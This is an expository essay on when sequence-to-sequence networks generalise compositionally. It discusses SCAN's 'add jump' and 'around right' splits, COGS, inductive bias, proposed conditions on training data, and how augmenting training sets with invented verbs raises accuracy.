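# When a sequence-to-sequence model can apply a learned function to a new argument

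## Applying a known function to a new word in SCAN and COGS

A person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "run twice" can carry out "jump twice" as soon as they learn the verb "jump". Machine learning researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. A model that has it gives the right output for a new combination by putting together parts it saw in training. Researchers have mostly studied this ability with small artificial languages, which let them control exactly which combinations appear in training. Two widely used ones are SCAN, which pairs commands such as "jump twice" with strings of actions, and COGS, which pairs simple English sentences with logical formulas.

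"X twice" is a function, meaning a pattern with an open place that turns whatever fills it, the argument, into output in a fixed way (here, by repeating it). In *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) write SCAN's functions in the form Twice(x) = x x, where the argument can be a single word ("jump") or a phrase ("jump left"). A primitive is a content word with its own output symbol, such as "jump" with JUMP. The question is whether a model applies "X twice" to "jump" when no training example combines them.

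### How a sequence-to-sequence model learns

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one string of tokens (words, in these experiments) into another. It usually consists of an encoder, which converts the input into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to produce the output one symbol at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible symbol and usually picks the most likely one.

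The network has to learn the rule for "twice" from examples. Its weights, the numbers inside it, start out random, so its first outputs are junk. Each training step takes an input paired with its correct output, compares the decoder's output with the correct string, and adjusts the weights to make that string more probable. Lake and Baroni (2018) repeated this step 100,000 times for each network in *Generalization without Systematicity*, the paper that introduced SCAN.

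To test the result, experimenters divide a dataset into a training part and a test part, a division called a split. Most of the thought in these experiments goes into choosing what to keep out of training. The score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items for which the whole output is correct. It gives no partial credit, so on a SCAN command that calls for 48 actions, a model that gets 47 right scores the same as one that outputs nothing.

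### SCAN's commands and rules

SCAN has 13 input words and 6 output actions. The table gives the rules from the supplement to *Generalization without Systematicity*. In the input column, *u* stands for one of the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", and *x* stands for any phrase without a conjunction. In the output column, each letter stands for the actions that the verb or phrase produces. The rules for "right" are the same as those for "left", with RTURN in place of LTURN.

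| Command | Output |
|---|---|
| walk, look, run, jump | WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
| *u* left | LTURN *u* |
| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN *u* |
| *u* around left | LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| *x* twice | *x* *x* |
| *x* thrice | *x* *x* *x* |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | *x*₁ *x*₂ |
| *x*₁ after *x*₂ | *x*₂ *x*₁ |

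Take "jump opposite left twice after walk". As nested functions it reads After(Twice(Opposite(jump, left)), walk), and it decodes from the inside out:

1. "jump" gives JUMP.
2. "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "twice" repeats that: LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. "after" puts its second argument first: WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.

SCAN's grammar has no recursive rules, so the set of commands is finite. Each of the four verbs and "turn" can take "left" or "right", which makes 10 directed phrases. There are 10 more with "opposite" and 10 with "around", and the four verbs without a direction bring the total to 34. Each of the 34 can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" adds 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808, for a total of 20,910 commands.

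### The random split and the "add jump" split

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a string one word at a time and carry a running state from each word to the next. They tried 180 configurations, varying network type, size and a few training settings, and ran each five times on every split.

The random split put a random 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. The configuration that did best across all the experiments, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what the running state keeps), got 99.7% of the test commands right, and the best configuration for this split alone got 99.8%. With only 4% of the commands in training (somewhat over 800), accuracy was still about 93%, but it dropped to about 54% at 2% and about 5% at 1%.

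The "add jump" split is the experiment from the opening paragraph. The training set contains the command "jump" by itself and every command without "jump", and the test set contains all the remaining commands with "jump". TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the data, *scan*, lists 14,670 training rows and 7,706 test commands. The grammar yields only 13,203 commands without "jump", so the other 1,467 training rows, a tenth of the set, must be copies of the single command "jump". This matches Lake and Baroni's report that they deliberately repeated the command so that the networks would be thoroughly familiar with it.

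The same LSTM that had scored 99.7% now scored 0.08%. The best of the 180 configurations reached 1.2%. In the typical run that Lake and Baroni looked at closely, the network got two composed commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both open with a bare "jump", the one use of the word that training had covered. (The same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command went far better, at about 90%, because the action LTURN turns up all over the training outputs anyway.)

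Changing when training stops helped only a little on "add jump". Lake and Baroni trained for a fixed number of steps, which can run past the point where a network generalises best. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiments with early stopping, setting aside a tenth of the training data and using the score on it to decide when to stop. Their networks reached 100% on the random split but at most 12.5% on "add jump", with a spread of 6.6 points between runs. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues trained a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, from scratch, and it did no better, scoring 3.49%.

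Bastings and colleagues also criticized SCAN itself because its outputs follow the command phrase by phrase, so a network can do well by moving a pointer along the command and translating as it goes. A high SCAN score is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to compose, but this criticism doesn't explain a score near zero.

The results added to an old dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity, and that neural networks lack the machinery for it. Marcus made a similar argument in 1998. Lake and Baroni considered their own results mixed, because the networks generalised well to new commands but failed wherever success depended on extracting a rule.

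### New strings, new pairings and new words

Although every test command in these splits is new to the model, the splits don't all test the same thing, because they differ in what the training data lack.

Some test commands are new only as whole strings. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) gives the example "look around left twice and jump right twice" from a random split. Both halves appear in training, alone and joined to other phrases, so a network can handle the command by combining two pieces it has already practised. Recurrent networks do this almost perfectly.

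Sometimes the function and the word are both familiar and only their pairing is new. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) created the "around right" split to test this case. They held out from training all 4,476 commands in which a verb precedes "around right" and tested on those. Training still included "jump right", "walk opposite right" and "look around left", so the model had plenty of evidence for what "right" and "around" each do. The same kind of LSTM scored 2.46%. In one error, it produced three of the four right turns but replaced the other with a left turn.

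But a new pairing isn't always hard. Loula and colleagues also ran a version that removed only the commands containing "jump around right" from training and kept "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right". The model again had to apply a known function ("X around right") to a known word ("jump") it had never been paired with, and accuracy was 98.43%. The model did better here because it had seen three other verbs before "around right", whereas in the harder test "left" was the only direction it had seen after "around".

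In "add jump", the word itself is nearly new. Training contains "jump" only on its own, as *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) points out, while the test uses it in every combination the grammar allows. Loula and colleagues argued that this is more a test of how fast a network can work out a usable representation for a new word than a test of composition. The network has no prior information that "jump" is a verb. The word is an arbitrary symbol to it, and the only evidence in training is that this symbol, alone, yields JUMP. Bastings and colleagues make the same observation.

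Lake and Baroni conceded that the set-up may be too opaque for a network, and they ran a version with a few composed "jump" commands in training, which helped only gradually. They still wanted success on the original version because a learner with the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times needs no evidence about what sort of word x is. It looks up "jump", gets JUMP, and applies the rule. On that view, the network's need for more evidence implies that it has tied "twice" to the particular verbs it occurred with.

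Both readings can be right. The near-zero score on "add jump" shows that seeing the new word by itself, however many times, was not enough for these networks. It doesn't mean that sequence-to-sequence networks can't apply a function to a new argument, since they did so in the 98.43% result.

### COGS

SCAN has only four verbs, two directions and no nouns. Kim and Linzen (2020) wanted a test closer to natural language, so for *COGS* they wrote a grammar that generates English sentences along with their logical forms. The input is a sentence, and the output is a formula that records who did what to whom. In the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", \*cake(x_4) and hedgehog(x_1) name the things involved, eat.agent(x_2, x_1) marks the hedgehog as the one eating, and eat.theme(x_2, x_4) marks the cake as the thing eaten. Semicolons and the word AND join the parts.

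The numbers are word positions counted from zero, so x_1 is the hedgehog, x_2 is the eating and x_4 is the cake. "Agent" marks the one who acts, "theme" marks the thing acted on, and the asterisk marks a noun with "the". Scoring is again by exact match, so one wrong index makes the whole formula wrong.

The COGS training set has 24,155 items: 24,000 sentences, 140 single words with their meanings, and 15 examples that introduce particular words in one use only. The generalisation set has 1,000 items for each of 21 types of gap between training and test. Eighteen of these types test lexical generalisation, where a single word appears in a known structure it did not appear in during training. In one type, for example, "hedgehog" is the subject of its only training sentence but the object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". The correct output is \*baby(x_1); \*hedgehog(x_4);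 like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4), which follows the same template as thousands of other sentences. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes these cases as filling fixed templates.

The other three types require structural generalisation, where a kind of phrase seen in training appears in a new position, or phrases nest more deeply than in training. In training, "on" phrases always attach to an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test includes sentences where they attach to the subject, such as "The cake on the table burned". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) draws the distinction between a word in a new position and a multi-word structure in a new position, regardless of which words fill the structure.

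Some of the lexical types in COGS closely resemble SCAN's "add jump" split. The word "shark" occurs in training only by itself, with a dictionary-style meaning as its output, and the model is then tested on "A shark examined the child". The hedgehog case gives the model slightly more information, since the word has appeared in a training sentence.

Kim and Linzen trained three networks of similar size from scratch, five runs each. All of them scored 96% or more on ordinary test sentences, drawn from the same grammar as the training set. On the generalisation set the Transformer averaged 35%, the LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions 16%. Scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Results also differed widely by type of generalisation. The Transformer got 99% when a verb seen only in the active had to appear in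 the passive, 87% when a common noun moved from object to subject, and 31% when one moved from subject to object. For "shark" it got 17% as a subject and 6% as an object. It got zero in both positions for a proper name seen only in isolation ("Paula"), and zero on all three structural types.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, have since raised the Transformer's score from 35% to 81% without changing the architecture much. They revisited basic settings such as the scaling of the word vectors, how the network encodes position, and when to stop training. The 2020 figure therefore reflects default settings more than what a Transformer can learn from COGS. But a model could reach 81% without solving any structural case. Because 18 of the 21 types are lexical and each type is equally large, solving every lexical case and no structural case would give a score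 of 85.7%. A parser described in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) has since reached 100% on all 18 lexical types, on a measure that checks the types of its output. It failed only when phrases like "on the plate" moved from object to subject, where it scored zero.

Jiang and colleagues trained Transformers with the same basic configuration on SCAN and COGS. Accuracy was about 83% on the COGS types that put a familiar noun or verb into a new role, including the hedgehog and shark examples, but only 3.49% on SCAN's "add jump". Both tests require the model to apply a known function to a word that barely appears in training. One difference is that COGS has 403 common nouns to fill its templates, while SCAN has three verbs besides "jump" that behave the way "jump" should.

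## Three conditions on the training data

The "add jump" training set fits the intended rule, that "X twice" means doing X two times, but it fits wrong rules just as well. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a wrong rule, that a command of more than one word never produces the action JUMP. Every training command obeys this rule, because the only one that contains "jump" is the single word "jump". A network that learned this rule would make no mistakes in training and would fail the whole test.

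Trained networks behave as if they had learned something like this. Jiang and colleagues found that in 79.8% of test cases their Transformer left out JUMP and repeated an output from the training set. For "jump left twice" it sometimes gave LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, which has the right structure but uses WALK in place of JUMP.

### Why a perfect fit isn't enough

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) notes that data always under-specify the generalisations that produced them, so more than one rule fits any finite set of examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, illustrate this with a quiz: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 8 if f doubles its input, 7 if f adds three and 6 if f is constant, and the one example fits all three rules. Which rule a learner settles on depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some rules rather than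 others when several fit.

Different types of network can generalize very differently from the same training data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several types from scratch on a single example, a string of forty copies of one token paired with forty copies of another, and then tested them on strings up to ten tokens shorter or longer. LSTMs learned to count, producing exactly one output token per input token in at least 99% of runs. Transformers produced forty tokens regardless of input length in more than 97% of runs.

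Another of their tasks closely resembles "add jump". It has 40 words, each with its own output symbol, and the function "thrice", which repeats the symbol three times. The training set contained every word alone and some of the words after "thrice", and the test put "thrice" before the remaining words. The training set fits the intended rule, but it also fits a rule that ignores "thrice" before the remaining words and outputs their symbol once. With 36 words after "thrice" in training and four left for the test, a convolutional network (which reads a string through a small sliding window) got all four right in 75% of runs. The Transformer never did, and in 82% of runs it ignored "thrice" on all four. The networks were tiny, but changing their size and the other settings reversed a preference in only 3 of the 136 cases that Kharitonov and Chaabouni tried.

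How simple a rule is depends on the learner. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured simplicity separately for each network, as the amount of information needed to specify a rule's answers to someone who already has the trained network. Answers to which the network assigns high probability take little information to specify. In the version with 36 words, the intended rule took 1.4 nats (a unit of information) with the convolutional network and 148 with the Transformer. The rule that ignores "thrice" took 50 and 6, respectively. So the rule that looks simplest to a person can be much the more complex of the two for a Transformer.

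### The conditions

One response is to build a network with a better bias. Jiang and colleagues also looked for a remedy in the data, and asked what a training set must contain before an ordinary network infers the function. Take a function *f*, let *B* be the set of arguments that training combines with *f*, and let *a* be a new argument outside *B*. They state two hypotheses, with two alternatives under the second. Since each is a requirement on the training set, "condition" is a handier name:

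- Condition 1: training applies *f* to a sufficient number of different arguments.
- Condition 2A: *a* and some member of *B* both appear in a sufficient number of distinct functions.
- Condition 2B: *a* appears in the same function as a sufficiently large subset of *B*.

To apply *f* to *a*, a model needs Condition 1 and at least one of 2A and 2B.

Condition 1 is that the function appears with enough different fillers. A learner that has seen a phrase with very few fillers may reasonably store the phrase whole, as English speakers store the idiom "kick the bucket", whose meaning doesn't carry over to "kick the pail". Each additional filler adds something to memorise, but the rule stays equally hard to learn, so at some point the rule should become the better option. Jiang and colleagues point out that in the "add jump" training set "X around left" occurs with only four words, "walk", "look",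 "run" and "turn". A network can memorise those four outputs without learning the pattern.

Conditions 2A and 2B concern the new argument. A learner that knows the rule for "X twice" still needs some reason to think that "jump" can be X. Jiang and colleagues call two arguments syntactically equivalent if they can fill the same places and every function applies to them in the same way. Under 2A, the evidence for equivalence is that the new argument appears in many of the same contexts as one known word. Their example is "left" and "right", which both appear in patterns like "walk X" and "jump opposite X". Under 2B, the evidence is that the new argument shares a single context with many known words. If a training set had "jump" as a command on its own, along with a hundred other verbs that appear both alone and with "twice", a learner would have good reason to expect "jump twice".

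(Taken literally, the wording of 2A would let *a* and its partner each appear in many functions without having any in common. The example makes it clear that Jiang and colleagues mean functions that the two words share.)

### The two splits as tables

The conditions are easier to check in a table of the training data, with functions as rows and words as columns. Condition 1 depends on the number of entries in the row for *f*. Checking 2A means comparing the new word's column with a known word's column, and checking 2B means looking along a row in which the new word appears.

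The table below shows the "add jump" split of SCAN. "Yes" means that training contains the combination, "test" means that only the test set contains it, and a dash means that SCAN has no such command. The rows for "right" would look the same as those for "left".

| Function | walk | look | run | turn | jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (bare command) | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| X left | yes | yes | yes | yes | test |
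| X opposite left | yes | yes | yes | yes | test |
| X around left | yes | yes | yes | yes | test |
| X twice | yes | yes | yes | – | test |
| X thrice | yes | yes | yes | – | test |
| X and walk | yes | yes | yes | – | test |
| walk after X | yes | yes | yes | – | test |

"Jump" appears in one row, the bare command, which it shares with three other verbs. Condition 2A is therefore weakly met, because "jump" has only one function in common with any known word. Condition 2B is also weakly met, because the shared row contains only three known words. "Sufficiently large" must mean a large number rather than a large proportion of *B*. Those three words are all the verbs that take "twice", so if it meant a large proportion, 2B would hold perfectly and the failure on "add jump" would be unexplained.

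In the "around right" split, by contrast, the new combinations involve a direction, so the columns are "left" and "right", and "walk" stands for any of the four verbs.

| Function | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| turn X | yes | yes |
| walk X | yes | yes |
| turn opposite X | yes | yes |
| walk opposite X | yes | yes |
| turn around X | yes | removed |
| walk around X | yes | test |

(The "removed" cell is there because Loula and colleagues took "turn around right" out of both training and test.)

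"Left" and "right" share ten patterns when each of the four verbs is filled in, and more if one counts those that continue with "twice" or "and". Condition 2A therefore holds about as well as SCAN allows. But "walk around X" appears in training with only one direction, so Condition 1 fails as badly as it can for a function that appears in training at all. Jiang and colleagues use the split only to illustrate 2A, and the failure of Condition 1 is an inference from their definition and the contents of the training set. That failure would explain why the LSTM scored 2.46% even though every word in the test appeared in training.

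This explanation looks incomplete, though, because splits with the same counts can give quite different accuracies. Loula and colleagues also tried holding out "right" directly after a verb ("walk right") and "opposite right" after a verb. In both splits, the function has again occurred only with "left", and "left" and "right" again share ten patterns. The model scored 23.49% on the first and 47.62% on the second, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points on the second. Loula and colleagues suspect that memory plays a part, since "around" takes four turns and "opposite" only two.

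### How to count

The tables also depend on decisions that the conditions leave open, such as what counts as a single function. In their list of SCAN functions, Jiang and colleagues write Around(x₁, x₂), which takes both the verb and the direction as arguments. Counted that way, "left" and "right" share two functions, the plain one and "opposite", rather than ten. But in their reasoning, they treat "around left" as a function of the verb alone.

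The definition of an argument also matters. Of the 34 phrases that can stand before "twice", 27 don't contain "jump", so in the "add jump" training set "X twice" has 27 different arguments if phrases count and three if only single words do. If phrases count, Condition 1 seems much better satisfied, and so does 2B, because all 27 also occur as bare commands. The LSTM still failed, which suggests that training on phrases as arguments does little to help a network treat a new single word the same way.

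A follow-up experiment by Loula and colleagues raises a harder problem. They added commands containing "look around right" to the "around right" training set, with no other verb before "around right", and tested the network on "jump around right". The function here is "X around right", and the training set contains it with exactly one argument. One argument was far too few for "walk around X", but here the network generalised almost perfectly.

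Condition 2A holds in both cases, so the conditions as stated don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the network had already seen "X around left" with all the verbs, and so had learned from a closely related function that different verbs can fill the X position. Condition 1 applies to each function separately and doesn't include evidence from similar functions. If this explanation is right, the count should cover families of similar functions, which is harder to define.

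### Necessary, but how much is enough?

Jiang and colleagues word both hypotheses as things that must hold, in other words as necessary conditions. A failure in a training set that meets them therefore doesn't count against them. In the "thrice" task with 36 words, the function has 36 arguments and the new words share the bare form with all of them, which is strong on Condition 1 and on 2B. The Transformer still failed. This is compatible with what Jiang and colleagues wrote, although it's a warning against reading their conditions as a recipe. (Some formal results do prove that shared contexts are enough, but only for learners that assume as much and languages that comply.)

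Success without the conditions would count against them, and the "turn left" version of Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiment may be a case. On the input side, the isolated command was in nearly the same position as "jump", but the network succeeded because LTURN was so common in the outputs. Either 2A and 2B aren't strictly necessary, or they should cover the contexts of a word's output symbol as well as those of the word itself. The second option would revise the conditions rather than defend them, since their original wording doesn't mention outputs.

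A more basic weakness is that "sufficient number" and "sufficiently large" have no values attached, so any success or failure can be explained afterwards by saying that the number was or wasn't sufficient. Researchers have proposed figures for related problems. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate randomly generated transducers, simple machines that move from state to state and write output as they read symbols. The networks learned a machine's behaviour completely or not at all, with a soft limit at about 400 examples for each move the machine can make. But that is a number of examples, while Condition 1 is about the number of different arguments. In the "add jump" training set, 3,612 distinct commands contain "around left", but only four different words fill X in them.

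The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle comes closer, because it counts distinct items and ignores repetitions. Under this principle, a learner will adopt a rule over N items if no more than N/ln N of them are exceptions. For 16 items the limit is 5.77, and *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) cites an infant study that fits it. In that study, 14-month-olds learned a word-order rule from 11 sentences that followed it and 5 that didn't, but not from 10 that followed it and 6 that didn't. By this standard, three verbs that all take "twice" are enough to learn the rule.

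Networks seem to need far more. Friedman and colleagues trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a small Transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, on a similar word-order rule with invented words. After four passes through the data, the models learned nothing from training sets of up to 4,000 sentences, even when every sentence followed the rule. After ten passes, they showed some learning at 2,000 sentences, so repetition mattered, contrary to the principle. Accuracy also fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant jump at Yang's limit in any of six tests. BabyBERTa isn't a sequence-to-sequence model, so these results don't transfer directly to SCAN, but the gradual decline is a reason to doubt that Yang's limit is a sharp threshold for every network.

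### Separating Condition 1 from Condition 2B

Jiang and colleagues tested whether adding new words to the training data raises accuracy. They copied training commands and changed a verb in both the command and the output, so that "walk left twice" became "walk0 left twice", with WALK0 in the output. Accuracy on "add jump" rose sharply, but we can't tell from this which condition was responsible. An invented verb like "walk0" joins the row for "X twice", which strengthens Condition 1, and joins "jump" in the row for the bare command, which strengthens 2B. Jiang and colleagues also say that their method improves both.

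The two conditions are also linked by definition. Condition 2B requires a large subset of *B*, so *B* must be large too, and strong evidence for 2B is always strong evidence for Condition 1. The reverse doesn't hold. Adding invented verbs that take "twice" but never stand alone would raise the count for Condition 1 without changing the count for 2B. If accuracy on "jump twice" then rose, the gain would be due to Condition 1. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (Zhou, Jiang and Bansal, 2023) separates the number of new words from the size of the training set and finds that both help on SCAN, but its new words come from the same copying procedure, so the two conditions still vary together.

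### Words that look equivalent and aren't

All of this assumes that the function should apply to the new word, but even SCAN has an exception, "turn". "Turn" and "walk" share six functions ("X left", "X opposite left", "X around left" and the same three with "right"), so by 2A a learner has decent evidence that they are equivalent. But neither "turn" nor "turn twice" is a command, and "turn" adds no symbol of its own to the output. Loula and colleagues removed "turn around right" and its counterparts from their splits because accuracy was systematically higher without them.

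Natural language has many more such cases, and Zhou and colleagues concede in a footnote that composing isn't always correct, for instance in translation. The English passive is one example. Most verbs that take an object allow it, and speakers readily use it with verbs they have rarely or never heard in the passive, as in "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". But "The meeting lasted one hour" can't become "One hour was lasted by the meeting". The passive has many arguments, and "last" shares the active pattern with a large number of them, so Conditions 1 and 2B both appear to hold, and a learner that relied on them would produce a sentence English speakers reject. Learners rarely hear either verb in the passive, yet they conclude that "defenestrate" allows it and "last" doesn't, a puzzle linguists call Baker's paradox.

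Part of the answer may be that when a word is common, its absence from a construction counts as evidence that it can't be used there. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, inserted an invented verb into a 100-million-word English corpus, always in the active, and trained Transformer language models on the result. They varied the number of occurrences from zero to 2,000. The more often the verb appeared in the active, the larger the gap between the models' scores for active and passive sentences containing it. Deleting most passive uses of ordinary verbs such as "drop" also widened the gap, but the effect was small, and for most of those verbs the gap stayed much smaller than for "last".

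If a model treats the absence of "jump twice" from the training set as a sign that "jump" doesn't take "twice", it is making an inference that is sometimes correct for English. It isn't clear that repeating the bare command has the same effect in SCAN as in English. Lake and Baroni found that accuracy was consistently worse without the extra copies, though it was already very low with them.

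## How many arguments the function has been seen with

Three verbs besides "jump" may be too few. Since 2022, several groups have tested this by adding invented verbs to the training data. They still showed "jump" only on its own in training, and small Transformers' accuracy on the "add jump" test rose from about 3% to over 99%.

An invented verb usually strengthens both Condition 1 and Condition 2B, so the improvement alone doesn't show which one matters. Only a few experiments can separate their effects.

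### Invented verbs at a fixed training size

A bigger vocabulary usually comes with a bigger training set, and the extra data might be what helps. To rule that out, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added verbs without adding data. The new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", follow the same grammar as "walk" and have their own output symbols. They deleted the repeated copies of the "jump" command, which left 13,204 training examples. As they added verbs, they discarded original commands and gave each verb an equal share of the set. With 100 verbs, each had about 130 commands. Each known verb also appears once as a bare command, and "jump" appears only as a bare command. The test set is the original one.

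Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both LSTMs and Transformers, and the Transformers reached nearly 100%, matching some architectures designed for the task. With few verbs, accuracy varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point, but it varied less as verbs were added. Moisio and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with up to 90 new verbs, keeping the amount of data nearly constant, and accuracy on "jump" rose from almost zero to as high as 93%.

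The networks did this after seeing a much smaller share of the language. The original training set contains every SCAN command without "jump". With 100 verbs, the same grammar yields 8,973,966 commands without "jump", so a training set of 13,204 commands contains about one in 680 of them.

Patel and colleagues checked that the result didn't depend on "jump" being the only new word. They started with 100 known verbs, added nine more isolated verbs next to "jump", and filled the templates of the original test set with all ten, which gave 77,060 test commands. Their best Transformer got 94.5% right. In another version, "jump" appeared only once, inside a longer command such as "jump twice" or "jump around left and walk opposite left twice". The networks scored close to zero with three known verbs, as in the original experiment, and were nearly perfect with 100.

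They then varied the number of verbs and the number of examples per verb separately. The Transformer needed fewer examples in total when there were more verbs, and in one setting it did well with about 2,000, less than a fifth of the original training set.

But a verb needs more than one or two examples to be useful. In one version of the training set, the number of composed commands per verb followed the squares, so with ten verbs the first had one, the second four, the third nine and so on. The networks generalised well with fairly few verbs. In a much more lopsided version, a tenth of the verbs had 500 composed commands each, three tenths had ten each, and the rest had one each. Here the networks generalised poorly, even though every verb also appeared as a bare command. An argument seen only once with a function seems to help very little, so the "number of different arguments" in Condition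 1 should probably include only arguments with at least a handful of examples.

Patel and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing known words from the training data for COGS, where small Transformers already did well on most new words. They picked 129 known words, kept only the 1,218 test items that don't use them, and trained on sets of 2,500 examples that included from few to all of the 129 words. Accuracy was lower when the training set included fewer of these words. COGS is therefore probably easier than "add jump" at least partly because it has many more known words, which had been only a guess from comparing the two datasets.

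### Copies of the known words

Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year with a procedure that doesn't need to know the grammar. They call it prim2primX, and it works like this:

1. Find pairs of an input word and an output symbol where one appears in an example exactly when the other does. "Run" and RUN are such a pair. "Twice" has no symbol of its own, so it drops out.
2. Go through the training examples. For each word in the list of pairs, draw a random whole number from 0 to some maximum. Zero leaves the word alone. Any other number goes on the end of both the word and its symbol, wherever they occur in the example. "Run twice and look" might become "run2 twice and look1", with the output RUN2 RUN2 LOOK1.
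3. Add the changed example to the training set and keep the original.

(COGS needs a looser version of step 1, because "paint" and "painted" share a symbol.)

The procedure never puts "jump" into a new combination, so the test is as hard as before. With five new words for each of the three known verbs, the Transformer's accuracy on "add jump" rose from 3.49% to 63.65%, while the LSTM's rose only from 0.58% to 3.34%.

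It isn't clear why the LSTM did so much worse here than in the experiments of Patel and colleagues. One difference is that there were only 15 new verbs here. Another is that Jiang's LSTM had 512 units per layer, compared with 64 or 128 in Patel's, and larger networks need more verbs.

Augmentation also reduced the share of test commands for which the Transformer produced the right structure with the wrong verb, from 23% to 0.5%. Wrong structures fell from 74% to 36% and made up nearly all the remaining errors. So a few copies were enough to stop the network from putting WALK where JUMP belongs, but not always enough for it to get the structure right in a command containing "jump".

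The gain didn't grow smoothly with the number of copies. The table gives accuracy on the 10% of the "add jump" test set that Jiang and colleagues set aside to decide when to stop training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| New words per known verb | Transformer (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 ± 1.7 | 0.7 ± 0.3 |
| 1 | 21.7 ± 15.3 | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| 2 | 77.2 ± 16.6 | 0.9 ± 0.3 |
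| 3 | 77.6 ± 15.8 | 0.8 ± 0.3 |
| 4 | 55.9 ± 8.2 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| 5 | 62.8 ± 15.6 | 3.3 ± 2.0 |

The dip after three is hard to interpret with five runs and spreads this wide, so I don't treat it as evidence of a threshold. Only the jump between one and two new words clearly stands out.

Using part of the test set to decide when to stop training also inflates these numbers somewhat, since the network was supposed to handle commands of that kind unseen.

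Two earlier augmentation methods recombine fragments of training commands, which adds composed commands with "jump" to the training set. prim2primX keeps "jump" isolated. The earlier methods scored 87% and 88% on "add jump", well above prim2primX's 65%. Jiang and colleagues then added a second new word, "dax", to the augmented training sets, again only as a bare command, and tested commands such as "dax around left twice". The two earlier methods dropped to about 6% and 8%, while prim2primX still scored 65%. prim2primX had taught the network something about verbs that carried over to "dax", whereas the earlier methods had taught it only how to use "jump".

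In 2023, Zhou and colleagues (an overlapping group) tested much larger numbers of copies. Their "2x", "20x" and "200x" training sets have 2, 20 and 200 copies of each known word, so three known verbs yield 6, 60 and 600 new ones. The sets grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies, but every network trained for the same number of steps. The group ran the experiment with their usual three-layer Transformer and with a six-layer one.

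| Training set for "add jump" | 3 layers (%) | 6 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 4.1 ± 4.7 |
| 2x | 77.4 ± 17.7 | 31.8 ± 26.2 |
| 20x | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 92.1 ± 4.6 |
| 200x | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

The smaller network goes from unreliable to nearly perfect somewhere between six and sixty new verbs, and the larger one needs more. Patel and colleagues found the same thing with Transformers. Their wider models were near perfect on SCAN's random split but did worse on "jump", and extra verbs made up part of the difference.

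In a richer language, however, sixty verbs may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues also built SCAN\*, a version with 200 verbs and no limit on how many phrases "and" and "after" can join. Accuracy on a "jump" test was 16.65% when training commands could be up to 500 words long and 47.31% when they could be at most 62 words long. Limiting each command to two different verbs gave 49.14%. The number of verbs was the same in all three cases. Shorter and simpler commands presumably make it easier to learn what each word contributes, and neither Condition 1 nor Condition 2B covers this effect.

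### Why more verbs favour the rule

Jiang et al. and Zhou et al. explain the effect with the argument behind Condition 1, that adding verbs gives the model more to memorise but doesn't change how hard the rule is to learn.

SCAN is small enough to count. A verb can combine with "left", "opposite left" and "around left", whose outputs are 2, 3 and 8 symbols long, and with the same three patterns for "right". That is 26 output symbols per verb. A learner that stores every combination has to store all 26 again for each new verb. A learner with the rule stores the six patterns once, also 26 symbols, with a gap where the verb goes. (Both have to learn each verb's own symbol, so the count leaves that out.)

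| Verbs | Combinations to store | Symbols in them | Symbols in the six patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 104 | 26 |
| 100 | 600 | 2,600 | 26 |

Even with four verbs, the patterns seem to take fewer symbols than storing each verb separately. But the rule also needs machinery that copies any verb into the gaps, which the table doesn't count. If that machinery took as much storage as 300 symbols, the rule would take more than separate storage with four verbs (326 symbols against 104) and far less with 100 (326 against 2,600). The figure of 300 is made up, and symbols are probably the wrong unit for a network, but any fixed amount of storage for the machinery gives a crossover at some number of verbs.

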